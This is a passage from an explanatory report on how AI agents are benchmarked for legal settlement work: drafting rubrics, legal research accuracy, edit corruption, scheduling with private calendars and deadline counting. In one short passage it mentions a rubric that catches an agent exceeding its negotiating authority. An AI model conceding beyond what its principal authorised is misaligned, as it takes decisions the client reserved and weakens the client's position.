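Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also use different judges and harnesses. Vals AI averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and runs the agents in an improved version of Harvey's harness, which includes instructions for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of three newer judges. At its July launch, it used its own harness, left out Harvey's document tools and required exact file names. The choice of harness can change scores a lot. On the public tasks, Geng and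 Liu raised GPT-5.5's all-pass rate from 3.8% to 11.0% by adding their legal harness.

Hallucinations cannot explain every row in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher in the version that penalises them, and Qwen 4 Max meets fewer criteria in that version even before the penalty. With only 120 tasks, the sampling error is about four percentage points for an agent whose true rate is 27%, so Vals AI's table does not show that Gemini 4 Argon is better than the models just below it. A law firm choosing between these models would learn more by testing them on its own files.

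### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

If every rubric had 60 criteria and an agent had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would have about a 10% chance of meeting all 60 (0.963^60). Gemini 4 Argon passed 27%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

*RRSI* (2026), a study of agent harnesses that used 160 of Harvey's tasks, reports rubrics of 20 to 100 criteria per task. Short rubrics are much easier to pass in full. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 47% of tasks with 20 criteria but only 2% of tasks with 100. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and the other half had 100, the average length would still be 60, but the agent would pass about 25% of tasks. Few real rubrics are likely to be this short or this long, so variation in length probably explains only part of the gap.

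The other explanation is that errors cluster, with some drafts containing many and others none. Geng and Liu's results on all 1,251 public tasks show this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, met 82.8% of the criteria and passed 11.8% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 2%, even with just 20 criteria in every rubric. One cause is a missing document. As *RRSI* explains, an agent that fails to produce a requested file fails every criterion tied to it.

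Clustering also means that a higher average need not mean that more drafts are complete. When Geng and Liu added their legal harness to Sonnet 4.6, the criterion pass rate rose from 82.8% to 90.2%, but the number of tasks passed rose only from 148 to 150. Nearly all of the improvement was in drafts that were still incomplete. A lawyer would probably have found those drafts more useful, but could not have relied on many more drafts without checking the file.

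The judge's mistakes affect these figures too. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), pairs of investment bankers independently graded 2,464 criteria on financial documents and agreed on 92.1% of them. Legal criteria may be easier or harder to grade, but all-pass scores are very sensitive to such disagreements. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a perfect draft meets, only about 55% of perfect drafts would pass a rubric with 60 independent criteria. A judge can also miss real faults and pass an incomplete draft.

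Software faults can also cause wrong grades. Vals AI found that its judges could not see insertions and deletions in Word's tracked changes, so an agent could have marked up a contract properly and still failed. Vals AI then corrected the harness so that the judges could see them.

### Whether all-pass grading is too harsh

A lawyer who plans to edit the draft may not need it to be complete. If Vals AI's private rubrics also average 60 criteria, Gemini 4 Argon misses about two per draft. Since 27% of its drafts miss none, the rest miss about three on average. A draft that meets 57 of 60 criteria could still save hours of work.

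Artificial Analysis publishes a near-pass rate for this reason. It counts drafts that miss no more than one or two criteria, but excludes any draft with a material hallucination. This is closer to how a supervising lawyer might judge a junior colleague's work, treating one omission as normal but an invented fact as a serious problem.

Geng and Liu sorted each agent's failures by cause. For their best combination, Sonnet 4.6 with the legal harness, about 43% of the failures were missing facts or wrong numbers or dates, and only about 6% were faults in the form of the document. Roughly a quarter fitted none of the named causes.

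A lawyer can spot a missing heading by reading the draft, but may have to go back to the invoices to notice that a settlement proposal omits the restaurant owner's $9,000 deposit. The lawyer also has no rubric showing that three things are missing or what they are. Someone therefore has to check the whole draft against the file, even if the corrections take only a few minutes.

The objection is right about usefulness, because all-pass grading treats a missing heading the same as a wrong settlement sum and gives no credit for a draft that is easy to fix. Geng and Liu's best combination cost about 81 cents per task in model fees, so even a flawed draft may be worth having. But a lawyer who wants to send a proposal without rereading the file needs a complete draft, and the all-pass rate is the better guide to how often an agent produces one. Experiments with lawyers are needed to show whether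 checking a draft takes less time than writing one.

### What the more successful agents did

Harvey also recorded the order in which agents read, searched, wrote and revised during the May tests. Grupen and colleagues compared the all-pass scores of runs with and without certain behaviours.

| Behaviour | Average difference in all-pass score |
|---|---|
| Checking the draft and then revising it | +1.5 points |
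| Checking the draft after writing it | +0.8 points |
| Reading more than 90% of the documents before drafting | +0.4 points |
| Making five or more tool calls at once | −0.5 points |
| Drafting without any later check or revision | −1.2 points |

These differences are large given that the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks, but they are correlations. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score and also corrected its own work most visibly, so some of the 1.5 points may reflect the difference between strong and weak models. Easy tasks might also leave an agent more room to revise.

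*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) provides some evidence against relying on a model to revise its own work. It tested models that revised their answers to a set of questions up to five times. The first revision added almost no correct information and sometimes removed some, and further revisions helped little. The paper recommends independent attempts or outside checks instead. Drafting differs from answering a question because an agent can reopen the invoices and find a fact it missed. Revision is more likely to help if it brings in new evidence than if the model only rereads its own text.

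Geng and Liu provide stronger evidence that checks help, because they changed the harness while keeping the model the same. With the required source inventory and final checks, Sonnet 4.6 took about 21 actions per task instead of about 7, and its criterion pass rate rose by 7.4 points. All-pass rates roughly tripled for GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but not for Sonnet.

The harness combines many changes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of checking. The harness also contains 1,251 written procedures, the same as the number of tasks in the benchmark. Geng and Liu kept the rubrics and the facts of each case out of these procedures, but an agent facing a new kind of dispute would not have a procedure written for that kind.

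### Settlement tasks and negotiated contracts

Scores on dispute work are close to the overall averages. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.2% of the criteria in litigation and 96.1% in international arbitration. Each area has only five private tasks. Both cover far more than settlement, and no published score measures settlement drafting alone. The public litigation tasks, for example, include drafting interrogatories (written questions to the other side) and checking whether a law firm overstaffed a case.

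The public collection contains tasks close to the work done between mediation sessions. In *Negotiate Class Action Settlement Agreement Contested Terms*, the agent receives 15 files, including summaries of earlier mediation sessions, both sides' term sheets and a letter from the mediator about the impasse. It has to set out each side's position on five disputed terms, plan a series of possible concessions and draft compromise clauses. It must also stay within limits set in an internal e-mail and check all sums against a financial summary. The rubric has 62 criteria.

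*Negotiate Settlement Agreement And Release Contested Terms* poses a similar problem in a construction dispute, with 52 criteria and 17 files, including one side's draft agreement and the other side's markup. In *Draft Settlement Agreement And Release First Version*, the parties have accepted a mediator's proposal, and the agent has to turn its terms into a full agreement. That task has 117 criteria. An agent that met each one 96.3% of the time, with independent errors, would meet them all and pass only about 1% of the time.

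Marten (2026), in *harveyai/lab*, lists other public tasks, such as drafting an employee's separation agreement and marking up a settlement with a government agency. Harbor, the site that hosts the list, also has a task on finding problems in an opponent's settlement proposal.

All three mediation tasks are for a party's lawyer rather than the mediator. Two of them ask for compromise clauses, and the agent puts these in the same document as the reasons for conceding them. That document is useful as internal advice, but the tasks as described do not ask for a separate version that is safe to send to the opponent.

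In June, Harvey added 500 tasks on negotiating contracts, with disputes as one of ten categories. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, describe a task in which the other side has returned a services agreement, after several rounds of negotiation, with new demands, including a right to terminate after a single bad month. The agent has the earlier versions, e-mails recording past concessions and a company playbook of the positions it may take. It must produce the next markup and an internal list of open issues.

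To pass, the agent must accept points where the parties have converged and keep bargaining over those within its authority. It must reject the termination right and refer the choice of governing law to a person. This resembles a settlement negotiation in which the client has authorised the lawyer to offer up to a certain sum. A rubric that includes the referral can detect an agent that drafts a good clause but exceeds its authority by conceding a point.

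Harvey's announcement gives no scores. Each stage is a separate test that starts from prepared earlier versions, so an agent's mistakes in one stage don't carry over to the next. Harvey plans interactive tests with a negotiating partner that responds. For a separate extension, Harvey created a fictional law firm with 266 matters and 250 tasks to test whether agents can find information across a firm's past work. That ability could help a lawyer looking for the terms of an earlier settlement, but the extension does not test negotiation.

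### Errors from repeated edits

A settlement proposal may go through many versions, and an agent can damage parts of the text that nobody asked it to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They gave each model pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first, so the final document should match the original if the model makes no mistakes. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

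The researchers repeated this for ten pairs, or 20 edits, and compared the content with the original after each pair, allowing for harmless rewording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg was not penalized, but changing it to 800 g was penalized heavily. The three best models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content by the end. They had lost only 3% to 6% after the first pair, so a short trial would have made them look much safer.

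About 80% of the total loss came from single rounds in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such round in 38% of its runs. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it. A reader of a settlement draft might notice a missing confidentiality clause but overlook a payment date that has moved by a month.

After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), but only 60% for documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files from the input raised its score from 72% to 78%. Giving it basic tools for reading, writing and running code did not help, although Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a better harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) might. These results are a reason for a mediator to give the agent only the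 clause it has to change and the documents relevant to it, then check separately that the rest of the agreement is consistent with the change.

The 25% figure does not apply directly to settlement drafts. The edits were deliberately demanding, and the models did better on local changes than on reorganising a whole document. Newer models probably lose less, since the scores of OpenAI's models on the test rose from 15% to 72% in 16 months. In the experiment, no one reviewed the text between edits. If the mediator compares each version with the last one she approved, the comparison will show a changed payment date even if the agent never mentions it.

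Small changes of wording are harder to judge. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), which examines AI edits to research writing, gives the example of "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". In a settlement, the same kind of edit could change "about 12 feet wide" to "exactly 12 feet wide" in the description of a strip of land that nobody has surveyed yet. Comparing the two versions would show the change, but the mediator would still have to recognise that it alters the deal.

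Other tests cover parts of the problem. *LEDGER* (2026) includes sequences of three to five edits, each depending on the one before, but uses general documents. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil cases as linked stages, so a mistake in an early pleading can affect the trial and the appeal, but the stages do not include settlement drafting. No published test appears to follow a settlement proposal through successive drafts, with both sides sending new offers and private comments between drafts.

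## Tests of finding the law

Harvey's drafting tasks give the agent a closed folder of documents, but a settlement also depends on law outside that folder. *Legal Research Bench*, from Vals AI, tests how well models find such law. In November 2026, the best model answered 56% of the questions completely and correctly. Models did worst on family law, where many people negotiate without a lawyer.

### What a settlement drafter has to look up

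A release protects the paying side only if a court will enforce it, and the conditions vary. In California, a general release normally does not cover claims the signer does not know about, so lawyers add an express waiver of that rule. Under federal law, an employee aged 40 or over who gives up age discrimination claims in a severance deal must have at least 21 days to consider it and seven days to back out.

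Some settlements also need a judge's approval, including class action settlements and, in most American states, settlements of a child's injury claim. Every state has a guideline formula for child support, and the judge presumes that the result is right. Divorcing parents who agree on a lower sum have to give the judge a reason to accept it.

Limitation periods, the deadlines for suing, determine how long the parties can safely keep negotiating. For breach of a written contract, the period is generally four years in California and six in New York. Tax affects what a payment is worth to each side. Compensation for a physical injury is usually free of federal income tax, but back pay is taxable. People who pay alimony (support for a former spouse) could once deduct it from their federal taxable income, but not under divorce agreements made after 2018.

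### What a citation checker catches

An agent can get the law wrong by inventing a case, misdescribing a real one, relying on law that has changed, or applying the law of the wrong state. A citation checker, which looks up each citation in a database of court decisions, catches only invented cases.

| Error | Example in a settlement | Does a citation checker catch it? | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
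| Invented case | A default clause rests on a decision that no court ever issued | Yes | A search for the case in another database |
| Real case misdescribed | The cited court refused to enforce such a clause, but the draft reports that it agreed to | No | Reading the case |
| Outdated law | A 2027 divorce agreement treats alimony as deductible | No | A citator for cases, the current text for statutes |
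| Wrong jurisdiction | The drafter counts six years for a contract under California law | No | Checking which state's law applies |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes two limits of Citation Lookup, the free checker on CourtListener. The tool opens the cited case for the user to read, but it does not check whether the case supports the draft. It also handles only one citation at a time, so if a mediator pastes in a page with ten citations, it looks up only the first. Developers can check a whole document through a separate service, which compares its citations with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. A flagged citation may still be real, since no database is complete.

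Citators, which track whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision, mostly come with paid research subscriptions. A citator for cases might not reveal the alimony error, because Congress changed the alimony rule by amending the tax code.

Misdescription can be very hard to spot. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes an error in which the model cites a real case on the right issue but invents a quotation that captures the gist of the decision. A lawyer who reads the decision and finds that it supports the point may still miss the false quotation unless they compare it with the court's text.

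### Earlier studies of hallucination

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) studied general-purpose models and found alarmingly high hallucination rates for verifiable legal facts, according to the ABA Journal article *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem*. The models also tended to reinforce users' mistaken beliefs about the law, which is particularly dangerous for people without a lawyer. For example, a father might ask how to stop paying child support now that his former wife has remarried, although her remarriage does not usually end his duty to pay.

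Companies responded by connecting models to legal databases, but Magesh and colleagues (2025) still found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, as *Legal Research Bench* recounts. Those tools used much older models, so the figures are not a guide to current error rates.

In October 2025 Vals AI compared three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. The AI products matched or beat human lawyers on accuracy, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only where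 the question needed the newest guidance, and Vals AI (2025) noted that legal products often search only their own databases while ChatGPT searches the open web. A closed database might therefore lack a recently changed tax rule or support guideline that a settlement drafter needs.

### How Legal Research Bench works

Vals AI's newer test, *Legal Research Bench*, is stricter. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions on American law, spending about four hours on each. They used new sets of facts to make memorised answers less useful, and kept only questions whose answer lawyers could agree on. Each question has a rubric with an average of nine criteria.

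The agent has five tools. It can search the web, search CourtListener's decisions, read web pages, retrieve passages from documents it has saved, and submit its answer. It has up to three hours per question, although 95% of runs finish within about 50 minutes.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every link it cites is valid. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met all the criteria but failed because a link was broken or did not lead to the authority the agent had named. The link check guards well against invented cases, but it doesn't test whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it, so catching a misdescribed case depends on the criteria.

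GPT-5.4 grades the answers. To validate it, the researchers had three lawyers and three candidate judge models grade 341 criteria from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 matched the lawyers' majority verdict on 87.4% of the criteria, compared with a human baseline of 83.4%. It agreed with the majority on whether a whole answer passed in 86.7% of cases. It was slightly stricter than the lawyers, so the published scores are a little low.

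One sample question concerns a Virginia freight company that leases two refrigerated trailers. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company stops paying the finance firm that owns the trailers. Virginia law requires the company to keep paying, because its promise to pay does not depend on the condition of the trailers. If it entered settlement talks believing it could stop, it would badly overestimate its position.

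Three agents failed this question for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case law and earned 76% of the available credit. A mediator could see at once that Kimi's answer had no sources, but she would need to know the law to notice what the Opus answer missed.

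### Scores and what they mean for a draft

The researchers tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, although it earned 85.4% of the available partial credit. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. In a settlement, an answer that explains releases well but omits California's rule on unknown claims could leave the paying side open to another lawsuit.

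By 5 November the scores had risen. Gemini 4 Carbon led the table on the *Legal Research Bench* website with 55.8%, and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 55.3%. The table uses 208 of the questions, so the leader is ahead by one answer.

Models answer legal questions more accurately when they have access to sources. When the researchers took away the tools and asked for an answer in one step, the share of fully correct answers fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 42.9% to 8.7%, and the worst model with tools beat the best model without them. A mediator who gets a legal answer from an ordinary chat should therefore check whether the model searched for it or answered from memory.

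But models that searched more did not do better. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and got 15.5% of its answers fully right. GPT-5.5 cost about two and a half times as much as Opus and scored slightly lower. In the November table, Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score, but Muse Spark costs $0.59 and takes five minutes per question, while Fable costs $23.06 and takes almost an hour.

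These comparisons show that a large bill or a long search history is poor evidence of good research. They are between different models, so they don't show that extra time is useless to any one of them. The length of an answer can also be a misleading sign of quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, compared with 536 in the lawyers' reference answers, and much of the extra text covered undisputed points that someone checking a clause the evening before a session would still have to read.

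The scores do not show whether a lawyer would do better, because the researchers did not have lawyers answer the questions under the same rules. The test is harder than many of the lookups needed for a settlement, such as finding the limitation period for a simple contract claim, but it is easier in that the agent is given the question. An agent drafting a settlement for an injured child must first realise that a judge has to approve the settlement, and only then can it research how to get that approval.

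### Family law and conflicting authorities

The 13 models answered an average of 14.9% of family law questions fully correctly, compared with 44.2% in health law. No model got more than 24.4% of the family questions right. In the November table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 45.5%, or 10 of 22 questions. With so few questions, the sampling error is about 11 percentage points.

Overall scores are a poor guide for a family mediator choosing a model. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 48.1% of all the questions fully right and leads in health law with 80%, but gets only 14% in family law. Family law may be so hard because the rules differ from state to state and often leave much to the judge's discretion, though the results do not explain the low score.

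Models also struggle when they have to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or overlapping state and federal rules. They passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the others. The gap appeared for every model and remained after the researchers controlled for rubric length and the number of sources required. Models passed 21.5% of questions that compare jurisdictions. They passed 28.7% of questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law, slightly above average, so outdated law does not seem to be a special weakness.

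Divorce settlements often require this kind of reconciliation. Suppose a couple agrees that the wife will receive half of the husband's company pension and a monthly payment, and that in return he will pay less child support than usual. State law governs how the property is divided and sets the child support guideline. Federal law generally lets the pension plan pay her only under a special court order, and federal tax rules determine how much of each payment she keeps. If the husband has moved to another state, the agent also has to work out which state's court can set the support. The agent can get each rule right and still miss that the judge may reject the reduced child support, which would undo the exchange.

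If this settlement raised three questions as hard as those in the test, and an agent had an independent 45.5% chance of answering each one fully, it would answer all three fully about 9% of the time. Real settlements will often raise easier questions, and an agent's errors may be correlated. Still, a couple without lawyers might rely on all three answers, and they might not discover a mistake about the pension until the husband retires.

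Models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more, so a mediator may get better answers by asking about the support guideline, the pension order and the tax separately. The researchers did not test splitting questions this way. Someone would still have to combine the answers, which is where the models are weakest, and that person should be a family lawyer when the terms depend on each other.

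### Astra for Law

Astra for Law combines OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with settings, tools and context for legal work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). The most important addition is a search index of more than 230 million web addresses, covering American case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that CourtListener supplies the case law and that OpenAI adds new sources daily.

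OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 of Vals AI's questions. It got 54% fully right, while GPT-6 Astra with web search alone got 38.7%. Both ran at their highest reasoning effort. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the cases in the reference answers. In a separate test, it retrieved up to 54% more of the relevant passages from the right decisions. Finding the right passage matters for a settlement because a court may mention default clauses several times in a long decision but rule on them only once.

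The comparison does not separate the effects of the index and the legal instructions, since Astra for Law has both. Vals AI's results suggest that adding case law search is not enough to explain the improvement. In its harness, GPT-6 Astra could search CourtListener as well as the web, and it scored 39.4%, almost the same as in OpenAI's test with web search alone. This is weak evidence because the two tests used different questions and software. The improvement might come from the statutes and regulations in OpenAI's index, better search within decisions, or the instructions.

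Astra for Law does not appear in the November table. Its score of 54% is close to the leaders' scores, but it comes from a different set of questions. An overall score also does not show how well the agent handles family law. If the agent found a case through CourtListener, looking it up there again confirms only that the case exists, which the search had already established.

Few family mediators could use Astra for Law at launch. OpenAI first offered it to selected law firms, Riley reported, and only in the United States, according to *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* (Taylor, 2026). A couple without lawyers could use the CourtListener connector instead, but they would have to find the support guidelines and tax rules elsewhere.

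## Tests of scheduling and of operating websites

Booking the next session and working out a legal deadline are different problems. A session can take place at any time that suits everyone who has to attend, but nobody can see all the calendars. A deadline has one correct date, which depends on a legal rule and on the event that starts the time limit. In tests from 2026, agents with private calendars often failed to agree on a time. The best models counted days almost without error but were much less reliable at deciding whether a legal time limit had expired.

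### Finding a time when calendars are private

Suppose the second session in the builder's dispute needs three hours with the mediator, both lawyers, the builder, the owner and the owner's business partner. The restaurant is busy on Fridays, and one lawyer could move a client meeting but would rather not. An ordinary program could find the free times if the mediator's agent could read all six calendars, but in practice each person discloses only some of their commitments and preferences, and may not mention a constraint until asked.

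The agent also has to know who must attend, such as the partner who approves the payments. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes 216 scheduling scenarios, half of them with constraints that the users don't reveal at first. An agent succeeds only if the final time suits every mandatory participant, and a separate score measures how many of the invited people can come. A time that suits everyone except that partner would fail, even though its attendance score would be high.

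Agents are poor at finding a meeting time through free conversation. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents a private calendar each and had them look for a 20-minute slot when everyone was free. Each of the 200 puzzles had between two and five possible slots, and the agents could not share their whole calendars. Talking freely, they solved 1% to 22.5% of the puzzles, depending on the model. Keeping a record of proposed and rejected times raised the best result to 40%. Adding a fixed procedure, in which the agents searched for rough periods, proposed exact times and then voted, raised success to between 42% and 63.5%. The models were small or old, so current ones would probably do better, but the procedure helped every model by a wide margin.

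The seven newer models tested in *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, placed between 77% and 93% of their meetings. In the test, five agents scheduled five meetings one after another, with three participants in each. The agents could move some existing calendar entries, but each move carried a penalty. A meeting counted only if all its participants entered it in the same slot and every earlier meeting still matched across calendars. Models that sent more messages did not reliably produce better schedules.

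A simple coded procedure scheduled every meeting. Each participant told the organiser how inconvenient each slot would be, and the organiser chose the slot with the lowest total. This took two messages per meeting, compared with about three or four for the models, but it disclosed a lot to the organiser. Another coded procedure, which disclosed nothing measurable, scheduled fewer than half of the meetings.

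In a settlement, the mediator is well placed to organise such a procedure, because both sides can send her their ratings without showing them to each other. The participants would have to answer honestly, as Zou and colleagues assume. A restaurant owner who wants to delay payment could claim to have no free day until April, and the program could not detect the lie.

Parties may also bargain over the date. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, assistants arranged meetings with other agents whose preferences were the exact opposite of their users'. The assistants almost always booked a meeting, but usually not at the best time available to the user. Gemini 3 Flash followed a careful process and secured at least half of the available value in 90% of the tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1. In one case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first slot it was offered, although the user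 already had a meeting then. Explicit instructions to act in the user's interest improved most models' results, but they still fell short of the best available outcome.

A lawyer's scheduling agent therefore needs information on which dates suit the client, as well as which are free. If the builder has wages to pay on 1 March, an agent that accepts 2 March books the session but weakens the client's position. A mediator's agent, however, should not favour one side's dates.

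### What replies about availability reveal

With each reply, an agent reveals something about a calendar to the other side. After each meeting, Zou and colleagues asked the agents how their beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes that made those beliefs more accurate. When every move carried the same penalty, DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed more than three times as much as Llama 4 Maverick. No agent revealed the private reason for an entry, such as a clinic appointment.

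An agent that says too little can also make schedules more disruptive. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed less than most models, but it also mentioned its own constraints, or how disruptive a move would be for it, far less often than the others (6.3% against 29.2%). When some moves were much more disruptive than others, its schedules had the most avoidable disruption and shared it least evenly, because the other agents could not avoid a disruptive move that they didn't know about. Llama 4 Maverick had low scores for both disclosure and disruption, so an agent can protect a calendar without making the schedule more disruptive.

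In settlement talks, the reasons an agent gives for accepting or refusing a meeting time can matter more than the time itself. "Not before the bank reviews the loan on the 23rd" reveals a financial deadline, and "any day this week" may reveal that a client is eager to settle. The agent could mark each proposed time as easy, difficult or impossible without giving a reason. It should also respond to only a few proposed times, since repeated answers can reveal the client's calendar, just as they can reveal a settlement limit.

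### A deadline that falls on Christmas Day

Counting a legal deadline requires no negotiation. Under Rule 68 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant can formally offer to let the court enter judgment against it on stated terms. According to Justia's *Rule 68* (2022), the claimant has 14 days after service to accept in writing, after which the offer counts as withdrawn. A claimant who does not accept and later wins no more than the offer generally has to pay the costs that arose after it.

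Suppose the defendant serves the offer on Friday, 11 December 2026. Rule 6 governs the counting:

| Date | Count |
|---|---|
| Friday, 11 December | Day of service, which does not count |
| Saturday, 12 December | Day 1, because weekends count |
| Friday, 25 December | Day 14, but a legal holiday |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26 and 27 December | The period continues over the weekend |
| Monday, 28 December | Last day to accept |

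The US Court of International Trade's *Rule 6. Computing and Extending Time; Time for Motion Papers* sets out the same method for cases in that court. An agent that instead counted 14 business days, as the mediator did for replies to her proposal, would get 4 January 2027, which is a week too late.

If the defendant serves the offer by post, Rule 6 may also add three days after the period would otherwise end, which gives Thursday, 31 December. A program that instead added the three days to the original 14 would get 28 December again. A cautious lawyer would accept by 28 December in any case.

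Holiday lists also change. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, announced in *Administrative Order No. 2026-04* that it would close on 24 and 26 December 2025 and treat both days as legal holidays for computing time, but it left all electronic filing deadlines in effect. To be correct, a deadline calculator would have had to add both days to the standard list of federal holidays without moving the electronic filing deadlines.

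State rules can differ from the federal one. Alabama's version of Rule 68 allowed ten days to accept an offer, according to USLAW NETWORK's *Offer of Judgment Compendium* (2021). Minnesota allows 14 days, and its rule, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, makes the offer irrevocable during that time. The builder is suing in a county court, so an agent that applied the federal rule could count the days correctly and still give the wrong date.

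### Why code should do the counting

A date calculator applies the same coded rule every time and can print each step. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models work out dates without a calculator, using Chinese statutes and court cases. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in their reasoning modes, correctly counted the days between two events in about 98% of questions. If a model had an independent 2% chance of error on each date, a case with 20 dates would have about a 33% chance of at least one error.

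The same models scored only about 69% to 74% when they had to decide whether a legal time limit had expired. These questions require the model to find the right rule and starting event as well as to count. A calculator can remove the counting errors, but the model or a person must still find the rule and the starting event.

In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) tested a system in which a model extracts dated facts from a judgment and ordinary code computes the deadline. They measured both parts on British employment cases, where claims had a time limit of three months less a day, paused during mandatory conciliation. Using facts that people had checked, the code reproduced six of seven rulings on whether a claim was in time. The seventh judgment did not state all the dates needed.

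When given the judgment and the legal rule, GPT-5.4 gave the exact deadline in three of the six cases where the researchers could calculate one. Its conclusion contradicted its working in two of its seven answers. Across the three GPT models tested, this happened in six of 21 answers. Each time, the model called a late claim timely, so a lawyer who read only the conclusion would have thought there was still time to file.

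The researchers then moved the starting dates to create 427 variants and ran them without human help, using the small model Gemma. On the variants that both methods answered, extraction followed by code was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when Gemma answered directly. But extraction followed by code gave no answer for a third of the variants. If those count as errors, it scored 60.4%, slightly below the 64.6% for direct answers. The variants came from only six judgments, so the percentages are rough.

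Whether the combined system is better depends on what happens when it gives no answer. If a lawyer then works out the date, the missing answer does little harm, whereas a wrong date stated confidently could mean losing the claim. The system was right 98.3% of the time when it had identified the correct starting event, but did little better than guessing when it had chosen the wrong one.

Checking only the dates a tool extracts may not catch all its errors. In a small pilot by Zhyrko and colleagues, a legal professional reviewed a tool's output on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 extracted entries were correct, but six relevant dates were missing. The tool also calculated one deadline from the date of a decision, although the legal period ran from the date of notification.

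Formal proof of a deadline calculation does not guard against wrong inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a program for German deadlines with mathematically verified calculations. In German law, a period triggered by an event starts the day after the event, while a period tied to a named date starts on that date. If a model puts a period in the wrong category, the deadline will be a day off even though the calculation is verified.

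For the Rule 68 offer, the agent could fill in the court, the rule, the date and method of service, and the passage that supports each entry, then call the calculator. The lawyer would check those entries against the documents. This would catch an agent that used the date typed on the letter as the date of service, or that treated an ordinary settlement letter that is "open for 14 days" as a Rule 68 offer. Such a letter expires according to its own terms, and Rule 6 does not apply to it.

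### How an agent operates a website

If a court or booking service has no connector, the agent can use its website. After each click or keystroke, the harness returns a new screenshot, which the model checks before choosing its next action. If the task calls for 28 December but the page shows 28 January, the model can go back.

A connector is preferable where one exists. It can send "2026-12-28" as a date field and receive a booking number or an error message. On a website, the agent may have to find the calendar control, move to the right month, click a small square and recognise a confirmation page. A pop-up or a new layout can interrupt any of these steps. A connector will still send a wrong date if the agent supplies one, but it removes errors in operating the page.

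Courts also restrict who may file electronically. In federal civil cases, people without a lawyer can do so only if a court order or local rule allows it. Electronic filing normally closes at midnight in the court's time zone, so an agent that uses the time on a client's computer in California could file three hours late in New York. Some court and case-law websites also forbid automated access in their terms of use.

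### LegalWebAgent's forms and bookings

The closest test to this part of settlement work is *LegalWebAgent* (Tan and Benyekhlef, 2025), from the Montreal laboratory behind PARLe-OPC. The agent makes a plan from the user's request, then reads each page's code along with a screenshot in which numbered boxes mark the buttons and fields. It was tested on 15 tasks that an ordinary person in Quebec might face, such as finding the nearest office for rental disputes. Twelve involved finding information on real websites. The other three, filling in one form and booking two appointments, were mostly on a practice site that the researchers built to avoid wasting public resources.

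According to the paper's totals, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 each completed 86.7% of the 15 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 80%. However, the paper describes three failures each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, which would make their score 80% as well. A single task changes the score by almost seven points, so the ranking means little.

The three models succeeded in seven of nine attempts to submit a form or make a booking. All three filled in and submitted the form, which had several pages and a calendar control. Claude also made both bookings, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek each failed the one that used an external Microsoft Forms page. Claude completed that booking in 15 steps, while DeepSeek repeated itself for 50 steps before failing.

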